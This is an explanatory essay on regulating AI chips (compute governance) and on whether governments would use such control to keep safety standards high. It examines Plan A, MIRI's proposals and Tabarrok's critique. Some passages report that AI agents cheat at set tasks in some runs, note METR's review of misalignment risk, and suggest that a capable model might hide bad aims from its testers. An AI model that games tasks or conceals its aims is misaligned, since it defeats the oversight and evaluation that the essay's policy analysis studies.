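# Whether Government Regulation of AI Hardware Can Be Expected to Keep Safety Standards High

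## What regulating AI hardware means and what the assumption claims

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. The leading developers use hundreds of thousands of them, in data centers that can draw more electricity than a city. Nobody can train the most capable models without these chips, so several proposals for making AI safer start by regulating them. Their reasoning is that a government that controls the chips can attach conditions to their use. Researchers call this approach compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. One recent example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A of 2026, would have the United States and China limit the pace of AI development by registering and inspecting chips.

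Such proposals work only if a government can control chips and then uses that control to keep safety standards high. (Safety standards here are requirements on how developers build, test, secure and release AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm.) Researchers have worked out in some detail how a government could control chips, but they often assume that it would use that control for safety.

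### What an AI chip is and who holds it

The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

AI chips differ from the chips in a home computer partly in their memory. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, joins one processor die to five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the later H200 as essentially the same chip with more memory. The connections between chips matter just as much. A large model does not fit on one chip, so thousands of chips have to work on it together and exchange results. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk, distinguishes AI chips from gaming chips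 on this basis, since gaming chips can be similarly powerful but pass data to one another more slowly.

AI chips are hard to separate cleanly from other chips. Nvidia designed its RTX 6000D for sale in China under US export restrictions and left out NVLink, its fast chip-to-chip connection. Tom's Hardware reported that the RTX 5090, a gaming card, costs about half as much and by some measures beats the 6000D at inference (running a trained model). If regulators define "AI chip" by fast connections, they will miss hardware like this, but a definition based on raw speed will also cover gaming cards.

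Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. According to the same report, Nvidia's designs provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, and Huawei's provide a small but growing share. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC packages with the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

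Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But the companies that use AI chips often rent them. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic was using the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s in December 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and owned very few of them. So a legal duty on chip owners would apply to cloud providers such as Microsoft, while a duty on model developers would apply to their customers, such as OpenAI. Google would face both duties, because it designs and owns chips, rents them out and trains its own models on them.

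### Why chips make a regulatory target

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account. It argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. The other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) have these properties to a lesser degree.

Detectability means that outsiders can find large concentrations of chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment to estimate that the computing hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle has a power capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts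 of power and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s. However, roughly one power estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the group covered 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. Sastry and colleagues say that learning this requires getting the operator to report it.

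Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. A cloud company, for example, can stop a customer's training run by suspending the customer's account. Nobody can cut off access to an algorithm in this way once its inventor has published it. A chip's capacity is also finite, so any capacity one developer is using is unavailable to others.

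AI hardware is quantifiable in that different chips can be counted in a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million "H100-equivalents", because a TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. The conversion is based on specifications on paper, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance, but there is no comparable unit for talent.

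TSMC's most advanced production depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds them, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new entrant cannot quickly develop an alternative. Sastry and colleagues add that the supply chain's concentration could change. It is already weaker in chip design, where Google and Amazon now compete with Nvidia, than in fabrication.

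All of this concerns what a government is able to do. The paper prescribes no particular policy, and it defines policymakers as "ideally legitimate" authorities, which leaves open that some may not be legitimate. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the paper's co-authors, including Heim and Anderljung, calls compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

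### The forms regulation can take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty hardware mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. A mechanism rated "near-term" still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Most of the mechanisms take one of six forms.

| Form | What it involves | Readiness, as Ansari rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A registry records each chip's identity, its owner and every transfer | Near-term |
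| Inspection | Officials visit data centres, chip factories and storage sites, on a schedule or by surprise | Deployable now, but labour-intensive |
| Licensing of sales | A seller needs government permission to ship chips to certain buyers or countries | Deployable now; export controls already do this |
| Know-your-customer rules | Sellers and cloud companies establish who a customer is and what the computing is for | Near-term; a customer can still split a job among several providers |
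| Caps on computing power | Developers may not exceed a set amount of computation, or connect more than a set number of chips, without permission | Reporting above a threshold is deployable now; limits on cluster size are near-term; caps that the hardware enforces need research |
| Controls built into chips | The chip itself counts operations, proves its location or stops when a licence lapses | Software location checks are near-term; metering and off-switches need research |

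The forms do more in combination. The Asterisk essay outlines a scheme in which a registry shows who owns large numbers of chips, and those owners or their customers must "preregister" each big training run. The developer declares what it is training, what safety measures it has in place, how its previous model did on a set of evaluations, and which evaluations it will run on the new one. Preregistration is the step that addresses safety, since the registry alone only lets officials identify whom to ask.

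Controls built into the chips would be the most powerful form of hardware regulation, but they are also the furthest from ready. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip has a usage allowance that falls as it computes and can be renewed only with a cryptographically signed licence. In another, a chip runs at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expires. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take a further four years to spread widely enough. Whoever signs the licences could slow or stop any laboratory that depends on those chips, so the signer's character matters a great deal.

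### The assumption and its five conditions

The assumption is that once a government has authority over AI chips, its officials will use that authority to make developers of advanced AI meet high safety standards, and will keep doing so for as long as the danger lasts. This assumption combines five claims, each of which can be false on its own.

*Purpose.* The regulator wants safety, meaning it gives real weight to preventing harm from AI when this conflicts with its other aims. Control over hardware does not guarantee this. In the words of the Asterisk essay, "A compute governance regime is only as good as the standards it enforces." A censor could use a registry of chips about as effectively as a safety inspector could.

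*Competence* means that the regulator can deliver what it wants. It needs staff, expertise, money, information, legal power and speed. The same essay calls for enforcement within weeks or months, and notes that the Bell antitrust case took about a decade. The regulator also has to keep its files on who is training what secret, since Sastry and colleagues warn that they would attract commercial and state espionage.

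*Independence* means that the regulator withstands pressure from firms and politicians who want something else. Heim and colleagues expect that companies might attempt regulatory capture, which means bending a regulator's decisions towards the interests of the firms it regulates, and that officials might see openings for corruption. They also point out that several co-authors of the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI, and say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would verify chip use and why anyone should trust those verifiers, but leave the answer to policymakers.

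The assumption also claims *leverage*, meaning that the regulator's power over chips changes how safe the models are. Chip records show how much computation went into a model, which Sastry and colleagues describe as only a high-level proxy for what the model can do. Finding out whether the model would help somebody build a weapon requires testing it. Without a reliable test of danger, a regulator who can halt any training run does not know which one to halt.

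*Durability* means that the other four conditions keep holding through elections, budget cuts, crises and changes in technology. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report their largest training runs and share safety-test results, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later.

Governments often justify chip rules by national security, which can be a different aim from safety. Sastry and colleagues describe export controls on chips as an effort to slow the technological advance of geopolitical adversaries, especially in military capabilities. Such a rule could fully succeed and still leave every domestic developer free to release an untested model. The two aims do overlap, since keeping chips from a terrorist group serves both, as does protecting a finished model from theft. The Asterisk essay treats export controls as a safety measure, a blunt way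 of keeping chips inside countries that enforce safety rules. The wording of a rule may therefore not show which aim it serves. Cases where the aims conflict are better evidence, such as when a safety test would delay a domestic laboratory that is racing a foreign one.

### A worked example

Suppose that each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, which sounds fairly comfortable. If they are independent of one another, the chance that all five hold is

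0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. To get the chance for the whole set back up to 80%, each condition would need a probability of nearly 96%.

Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the chance that all five conditions hold can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. The chance is 80% if the conditions always hold or fail together. It drops to 0 if no two ever fail in the same case, because each condition fails in 20% of cases and the five failures then add up to 100%.

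The truth is presumably somewhere in between. A government that takes AI seriously will probably fund its regulator, protect it from lobbying and write lasting laws, which raises the chance that all five conditions hold. Suppose there is a 75% chance of such a government, and that each condition has a 95% chance of holding under it and a 35% chance under any other. The average for each condition is still 80%, but the chance of all five rises to about 58%. However, an agency that recruits its experts from AI companies may gain competence but lose independence, which would lower the chance that all five hold.

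(There is also a reading on which correlation drops out. If 80% is the chance of each condition *given that the ones before it hold*, the product is 33% whatever the connections between them. Anyone who offers such percentages should say which kind they are.)

These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the probabilities. A known weakness of the method is that splitting a plan into enough conditions can make almost any plan look hopeless. Ten conditions at 80% each would give 11%, but the drop from 33% would come from the splitting, unless there were reason to think each smaller condition was as doubtful as the larger ones.

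In practice, these conditions may be only partly met. An agency may inspect half the data centres it should, or resist pressure from chip makers but yield to the White House. Partial success still has some value, since an agency with poor safety tests can still make companies protect their models from theft. How much value depends on the harm. A regulator that prevents most harms has done a good job if those harms are frequent and limited, but if a single model could cause a catastrophe, missing one training run may be enough to allow it.

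## The case for expecting regulators to keep standards high

People who want governments to regulate AI chips usually argue from four premises that don't require officials to be wise: companies left to themselves provide too little safety; only a state can bind all of them; chips are so easy to find and count that even a mediocre agency could control them; and a simple rule, such as a cap on computing power, is easier for officials to administer than a detailed technical standard. If all four are true, a government with ordinary failings could still do better than the market.

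### Why companies supply too little safety

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A developer that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue, but if the model helps somebody start a pandemic, nearly all the victims will have no connection to the company. Courts can make the developer pay for some of the damage, but a company worth $1 trillion that does $100 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of it.

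A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each extra billion dollars a company spends on safety halves whatever risk of disaster remains. A company that looks only at its own costs will keep spending until another dollar saves it less than a dollar of expected loss. At that point the remaining risk is

p = m / (k × s × D)

where D is the damage in billions of dollars, s is the share of it that the company bears, k is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2, because each billion halves the risk), and m is what a dollar's worth of safety really costs the company. With D at 100,000, a company that bore all the damage would stop at a risk of about 1 in 69,000. One that bears 1% of it stops at about 1 in 690. Competition then raises m, since a month of extra testing is a month in which a rival can take customers. If that doubles the price of safety, the company stops at about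 1 in 350.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the model leaves out considerations that would raise s. Executives would die in the worst catastrophes along with everyone else, and a company could lose its reputation long before any court got involved. Still, lowering the probability from 1 in 690 to 1 in 69,000 would cost only about $6.6 billion more in this example, and the company would have no financial reason to spend it.

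The AI Futures Project gives an example of the racing problem in *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to its Plan A. Many AI researchers agree that having models reason in readable text helps safety, because people can check the reasoning for signs of trouble. But a model that reasoned in an unreadable internal code might perform better. Each company therefore has a reason to work on such models, if only because a competitor may be, even when all of them would prefer that nobody did.

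Companies' conduct in 2026 partly fits this argument. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in a November statement, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Competition makes a promise to stop alone especially hard to keep, because a company that keeps it loses ground to every company that never made one.

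METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, much of the safety margin will disappear as the models improve.

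In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with figures on how often AI agents cheat at the tasks people set them. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A rate below 1% is evidently achievable, yet some companies sell models with far higher rates. Differences in corporate standards can't fully explain this, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, which means two models from one company can differ almost as much as the best and worst on the list. OpenAI also reached its 0.8% without a regulator setting the target.

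Other evidence suggests that companies can raise standards on their own. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI described agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements deserve some weight because private access can lead to criticism of the company that grants it. METR based part of its criticism of Anthropic on examples that the public version of its review leaves out. But these are two of the more willing companies, and an evaluator who finds a problem cannot stop a release. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier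 AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

### Why it takes a state

A company that adopts a higher safety standard cannot impose it on its rivals. A voluntary agreement would not bind companies that declined to sign, and they would gain most from the others' restraint. A supplier such as TSMC could in principle refuse to serve customers without a safety certificate, but it would lose revenue by policing an industry that hasn't asked it to. A government can make the standard compulsory, inspect companies and punish those that refuse to comply.

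In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is useful evidence that companies will not pace development on their own, because the signatories know the pressures from the inside and many of them would lose money in a slowdown. It is only weak evidence of how well a government would do it.

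Companies also influence the laws they ask for, and a company that sincerely wants rules for everyone may still prefer the ones that cost it least. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in Transformer, takes Anthropic's chief executive at his word about the dangers of AI and concludes that strong regulation is needed soon. It argues that Anthropic should push for more than federal transparency legislation, and says the company has watered down bills in the past.

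Even if only a state can bind every laboratory, the United States can bind its own but not Chinese ones. Plan A tries to solve this with a treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July that he now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is wrong about that, binding every laboratory would require the two rival states to act together, which is much harder than one state acting alone.

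### How chips became the target

The idea of controlling AI through the chip supply is older than today's AI industry. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from around 2012, Gwern argued that governments could slow computing progress by regulating chip factories. The essay addressed the danger of brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software and would need enormous computing power. At the time, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and TSMC was planning one for 2015 that would cost more than $26 billion. Such factories are few and too conspicuous to run in secret.

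Gwern argued on the forum LessWrong that economies of scale push chip production towards a few huge plants, which a state can find and, if necessary, shut by force. This was a reply to readers who raised the usual objection, that regulation would drive production underground. Gwern's essay considers only whether slowing chip development is feasible. Gwern writes that a case for wanting to slow it would have to be very solid, and declines to make one.

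In a 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues moved the target from chip factories in general to the specialised chips behind large AI models. They describe three ways a government can use control over compute. It can gain visibility by learning who has the capacity to train advanced models. It can change the allocation of chips, for example by giving more of them to safety researchers. It can also enforce rules by denying computing power to those who break them.

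This newer approach would do far less damage to the rest of the economy than Gwern's, but it relies much more on the regulator's judgement. Officials who only want chips to improve more slowly do not have to know what anybody is computing. Officials who want to allocate chips to good uses have to decide which uses are good, and they cannot enforce a safety rule until one exists.

### How good the regulator has to be at counting

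The argument that a mediocre agency would be good enough is most convincing for finding hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. They would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none were removed. An agency can train people to do this without hiring machine-learning researchers.

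Inspectors would also get many chances to catch a large cheat. If someone brings in 100,000 hidden chips as 100 shipments of 1,000, and inspectors catch each shipment only 10% of the time, the chance that all 100 get through is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003%. With ten shipments of 10,000 the chance is 35%, so the cheat would prefer a few big shipments, which are presumably easier to spot. But this calculation assumes that inspectors fail at random. A bribed official at the right port could let all 100 shipments through, so the argument is weaker if the regulator is corrupt than if it is only careless.

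Under the estimates for Plan A, few chips would stay hidden. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not listed as an author, says in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in enormous data centres and the rest through the sales records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. He reports the team's calculation that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. According to the summary in Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

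Training AI on ordinary computers is a possible loophole in chip regulation, though apparently a small one for now. Alexander's July 2026 reply to Plan A's critics, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, cites the plan's estimate that training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run spread across separate locations had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, and it used AI chips.

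All this makes the counting premise the best supported of the four. But counting chips is only part of keeping safety standards high, because an agency that knows where every chip is may still approve a dangerous training run.

### Why a simple rule might need less expertise

A detailed safety standard is hard to apply. If the law requires a developer to show that its model will not deceive its operators, officials have to assess an argument about a system that its own makers only partly understand. The test may also fail because, as Kokotajlo points out to Rodriguez and Cox, a capable model with bad aims might realise that it has them and hide them until it no longer needs to. A cap on computing power avoids this problem because it applies to all models above a certain size, whether or not anyone can tell which ones are dangerous.

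The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, takes this reasoning furthest. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computation in any training run, and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying their use. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the answer *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* suggests making it illegal to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100 chips. Nine of them would cost $270,000 or more by its estimate, so the limit would affect few hobbyists.

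The limit leaves a wide margin. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Eight of them, running at 40% of that speed, would perform about 10²³ operations in a year. At that rate, they would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

MIRI justifies such a low limit by arguing that setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. A limit that is too low stops some people from pursuing interesting projects, while one that is too high means, in MIRI's words, that "everyone dies". On this view, the regulator doesn't need the expertise to work out exactly where the danger begins. The reasoning is sound if one accepts that a slightly larger cluster carries a real chance of killing everyone. Someone who puts that chance at one in a trillion will weigh the lost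 research quite differently, and a government that agrees with them won't adopt the limit in the first place.

Simple caps also go out of date. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a cap would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years to keep the same abilities out of reach. MIRI acknowledges that AI will not always need huge amounts of computing power, so it also wants a ban on research, which is a much more complicated rule. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of Plan A on LessWrong, predicts that the line between legitimate and forbidden research will be fuzzy enough to cause far more conflict than the taboo on human cloning does.

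Even choosing the number can be contentious. The same review quotes Plan A's scenario for 2032, in which the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and chips equal to 5 billion H100s. A cap per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a cap based on what each country already has. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. Clerks can apply a number once it is set, but agreeing on one takes diplomats and probably a fair amount of technical advice.

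### What Plan A would have governments do

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines the four premises in one programme. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". It is written as a story that runs to 2040, with technical supplements. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%.

The proposed preparations are chip tracking, whistleblower protections, more AI expertise in government, and limits on how companies divide their computing power, such as 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. In the story, AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president offers China a joint regulatory regime.

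Under the agreement, the two governments take control of the supply of new chips. Chip factories and the companies that buy from them register and accept inspections, and buyers need further permission to resell. Next, the governments track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check the other's chips. Monitoring devices for these sites would take a year or two to develop. Alexander explains that software on the chips would eventually let either government halt them at any time, and that both would rely on cruder off-switches until the software is ready.

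The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes two kinds of data centre. "Inference" centres only run approved models for customers. Research centres may train new ones, so they must make nearly all of their code and experiments public. The model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay inside, and a limit of roughly one megabyte a second on outgoing data makes them hard to steal.

From the early 2030s, the two countries gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Companies keep building and selling AI throughout, but after 2030 they are not allowed to train new open-weight models (ones that anybody can download).

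Plan A would protect against bad regulators in two ways. First, if American officials went easy on an American company, Chinese auditors could notice and, as rivals, would have every reason to object. Second, academics, competitors and members of the public could read the same evidence as the officials and criticise a weak decision. Today, according to the supplement, officials would have to get their technical advice largely from the companies they regulate.

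That second protection would let many more algorithms leak. The authors roughly estimate that 67% of new algorithms would leak to secret projects under full research transparency, against 14% under their most secretive option. They accept the leaks in order to get better regulation, because poor regulation worries them more than covert projects do. They wrote one of the most detailed proposals for regulating AI hardware, and they don't take good regulators for granted.

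Neither protection determines what the rules should be. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, quotes an episode set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a promising way to make models learn on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree on a ban. The critique objects that the plan leaves such decisions to the balance of power, which gives no reason to expect wise ones. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that even muddling through under full transparency would be better than the status quo. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a rival's auditors are useful only when the rival disagrees. If both governments wanted to raise the ceiling too early, mutual inspection would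 confirm that both were doing so but would not prevent it.

The story also assumes that the United States makes good decisions. Alexander acknowledges that it "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave naturally. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this is the central flaw, because a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the plan, gives some reason to think that less would be enough. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", since verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves. That seems plausible if a government means well but does the job badly, and less so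 if it wants the inspections but drops the transparency.

### Bearable or safe

Alexander wrote his July defence of Plan A's chip rules for readers who had called them Orwellian. He compares the rules with US regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories register with the government and submit to inspections, pharmacies do much the same, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients find the system infuriating, and it sometimes contributes to shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people who don't make, sell or take these drugs never notice the rules. Alexander argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

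Alexander writes that the burden would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of annoyance among American industries to about the 95th. A footnote gives the guesses behind this figure. Alexander's own was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. The figure in the text is rather more pessimistic than his own guess. These are opinions, not measurements, but all three imply a heavily regulated industry of a familiar kind.

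This is a fairly good reply to the charge of dystopia, at least for the rules on factories and data centres, but it doesn't show that the rules would make AI safe. A percentile of annoyance measures the burden of regulation on an industry, and an industry can be at the 95th percentile with rules that prevent nothing. The comparison with medicines is limited in the same way. Alexander uses it to show that patients and companies can live with the controls, but gives no figures on how much addiction or misuse they prevent. Plan A also aims to avert a global dictatorship. Alexander writes "Who knows?" about whether its way of slowing AI down and spreading power would do that, and he worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it.

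Showing that the rules place little burden on the public still helps the case, because governments are more likely to pass such rules and less likely to repeal them. This is a reason to expect chip regulation to last, but a much weaker reason to expect officials to use their power for safety.

The better argument for expecting high standards is that officials have their own interest in safety. Kokotajlo makes this argument to Rodriguez and Cox by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to go off by accident, and a president can't use them to take over the country. But Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on their makers under current conditions. A government that believed this would want strict standards for its own laboratories. The argument depends on officials believing it, and by Alexander's account, even in Plan A's story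 the necessary political support doesn't arrive before 2028 or 2029.

His essay also describes two recent US government decisions that offer mixed evidence. The January 2026 chip rule imposed customer checks and outside testing on chip makers, but in his view it served a misguided plan to sell certain chips to China. The government also temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because people might use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. The ban is evidence that officials will hold up a leading American product for safety reasons, though security agencies already understood the dangers involved. Officials also acted against the model directly, without needing control of the chips.

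## The case that governments' incentives work against safety

A government with ordinary failings can improve on the market only if those failings don't affect the things safety depends on. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that they will. He accepts that AI companies put the world at risk and that competition may push them to move too fast, but he thinks supporters of regulation must also show that government involvement would make companies behave better.

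Tabarrok's argument has four premises. Officials answer to voters in one country, and only until the next election. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside that country or after that election. States gain from having better military AI than their rivals. And politicians do favours for small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. He concludes that regulation would spare the most dangerous uses of AI and hold back the useful ones.

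The essay covers AI regulation in general and doesn't discuss chips. But a government that decides who may have chips has more power over AI than one that only reviews finished models. If Tabarrok is right about the incentives, hardware regulation would do more damage than milder regulation.

### Voters, borders and elections

Tabarrok expects governments to ignore harm that would fall on foreigners or come after their term in office. He points to public debt and climate change, where he thinks they have left the burden to foreigners and future generations. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so Americans would be about 4% of the dead if a catastrophe killed everyone. If the danger were spread evenly over the next thirty years, about 13% of it would fall within a president's four-year term. Only about half of one per cent of the expected harm would therefore fall on Americans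 during that term.

Half of one per cent of the harm can still be very large. If the chance of everyone dying during a president's four-year term is 1%, the expected number of American deaths is about 3.4 million, roughly twenty times as many as die on American roads in four years. A president who cared nothing for foreigners, or for anything after leaving office, would still have a very good reason to act. So the premise shows that governments, like companies, will do too little about the danger, but not that they will do nothing. What governments do also depends on whether officials believe in the danger. Seth Herd, replying to Tabarrok on the forum LessWrong, wrote that very few people in government understood the argument that the danger is real, and that some might change their minds for the sake of their children and grandchildren.

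Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusts governments for being short-sighted would trust companies that care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies weigh future costs better, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer, for example, has a reason not to exhaust the soil, since that would lower the sale price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has no similar asset to sell.

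The farm example covers harm that comes later, but not harm to other people. Ruined soil lowers the price of the farm because the next owner would bear the loss. An AI company would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe, so its share price reflects only that part. Investors have even less reason to price in extinction, since no investment would pay out afterwards. cousin_it's own reply was that the argument proves too much, since representatives who followed only their self-interest would obey the highest bidder, and democracy would be pointless.

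A Gallup poll found that 97% of Americans support regulating AI (Sludge, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. But much of the public anger concerns electricity bills, jobs and life near the data centres, and officials can respond to all of that without making AI models safer. Tabarrok gives an early example from a 2023 Senate hearing, where Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs.

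There is also evidence that governments sometimes take catastrophic risk seriously. David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why President Biden's commerce secretary had chosen Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, for a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute if governments always put safety last. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British equivalent, wrote that many smart people there took the dangers seriously, but that he didn't fully understand how this had come about and that it felt "contingent and precious". In 2025, both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The renaming is only weak evidence of a change in the institutes' work, but Sourbut was right to worry about how long such arrangements last. The appointments refute the claim that governments ignore catastrophic risk, but a government might not keep paying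 attention to it for as long as hardware regulation would need.

### The state as a user of AI

Tabarrok expects governments to restrict private AI while racing to put AI into their own weapons, much as they regulated civilian nuclear power while building nuclear arsenals. He expects them to want AI for predictive policing and propaganda too. On this view, regulation slows AI overall but speeds up its worst uses relative to the others.

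Mathers replied that regulating AI companies and funding military AI are separate choices. A state could leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so fear of military AI is no reason to leave OpenAI alone. And because companies do much of the basic research for commercial reasons, rules that slow them down would also slow military AI, whatever the government intended.

This is a good reply to Tabarrok's general argument, but it is weaker for chips. Suppose companies use 95 of every 100 AI chips and the armed forces use five. If a new rule halves the companies' use and exempts the armed forces, the military share rises from 5% to about 9.5%, although the military has no more chips than before. That is the kind of relative speed-up Tabarrok describes, and it adds no new danger by itself. But if the armed forces also buy the 47.5 chips that companies may no longer use, they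 will have more than ten times as many as they started with. A proposal for chip licensing therefore needs to specify whether military projects count towards the limit, because Tabarrok's objection largely stands if they don't.

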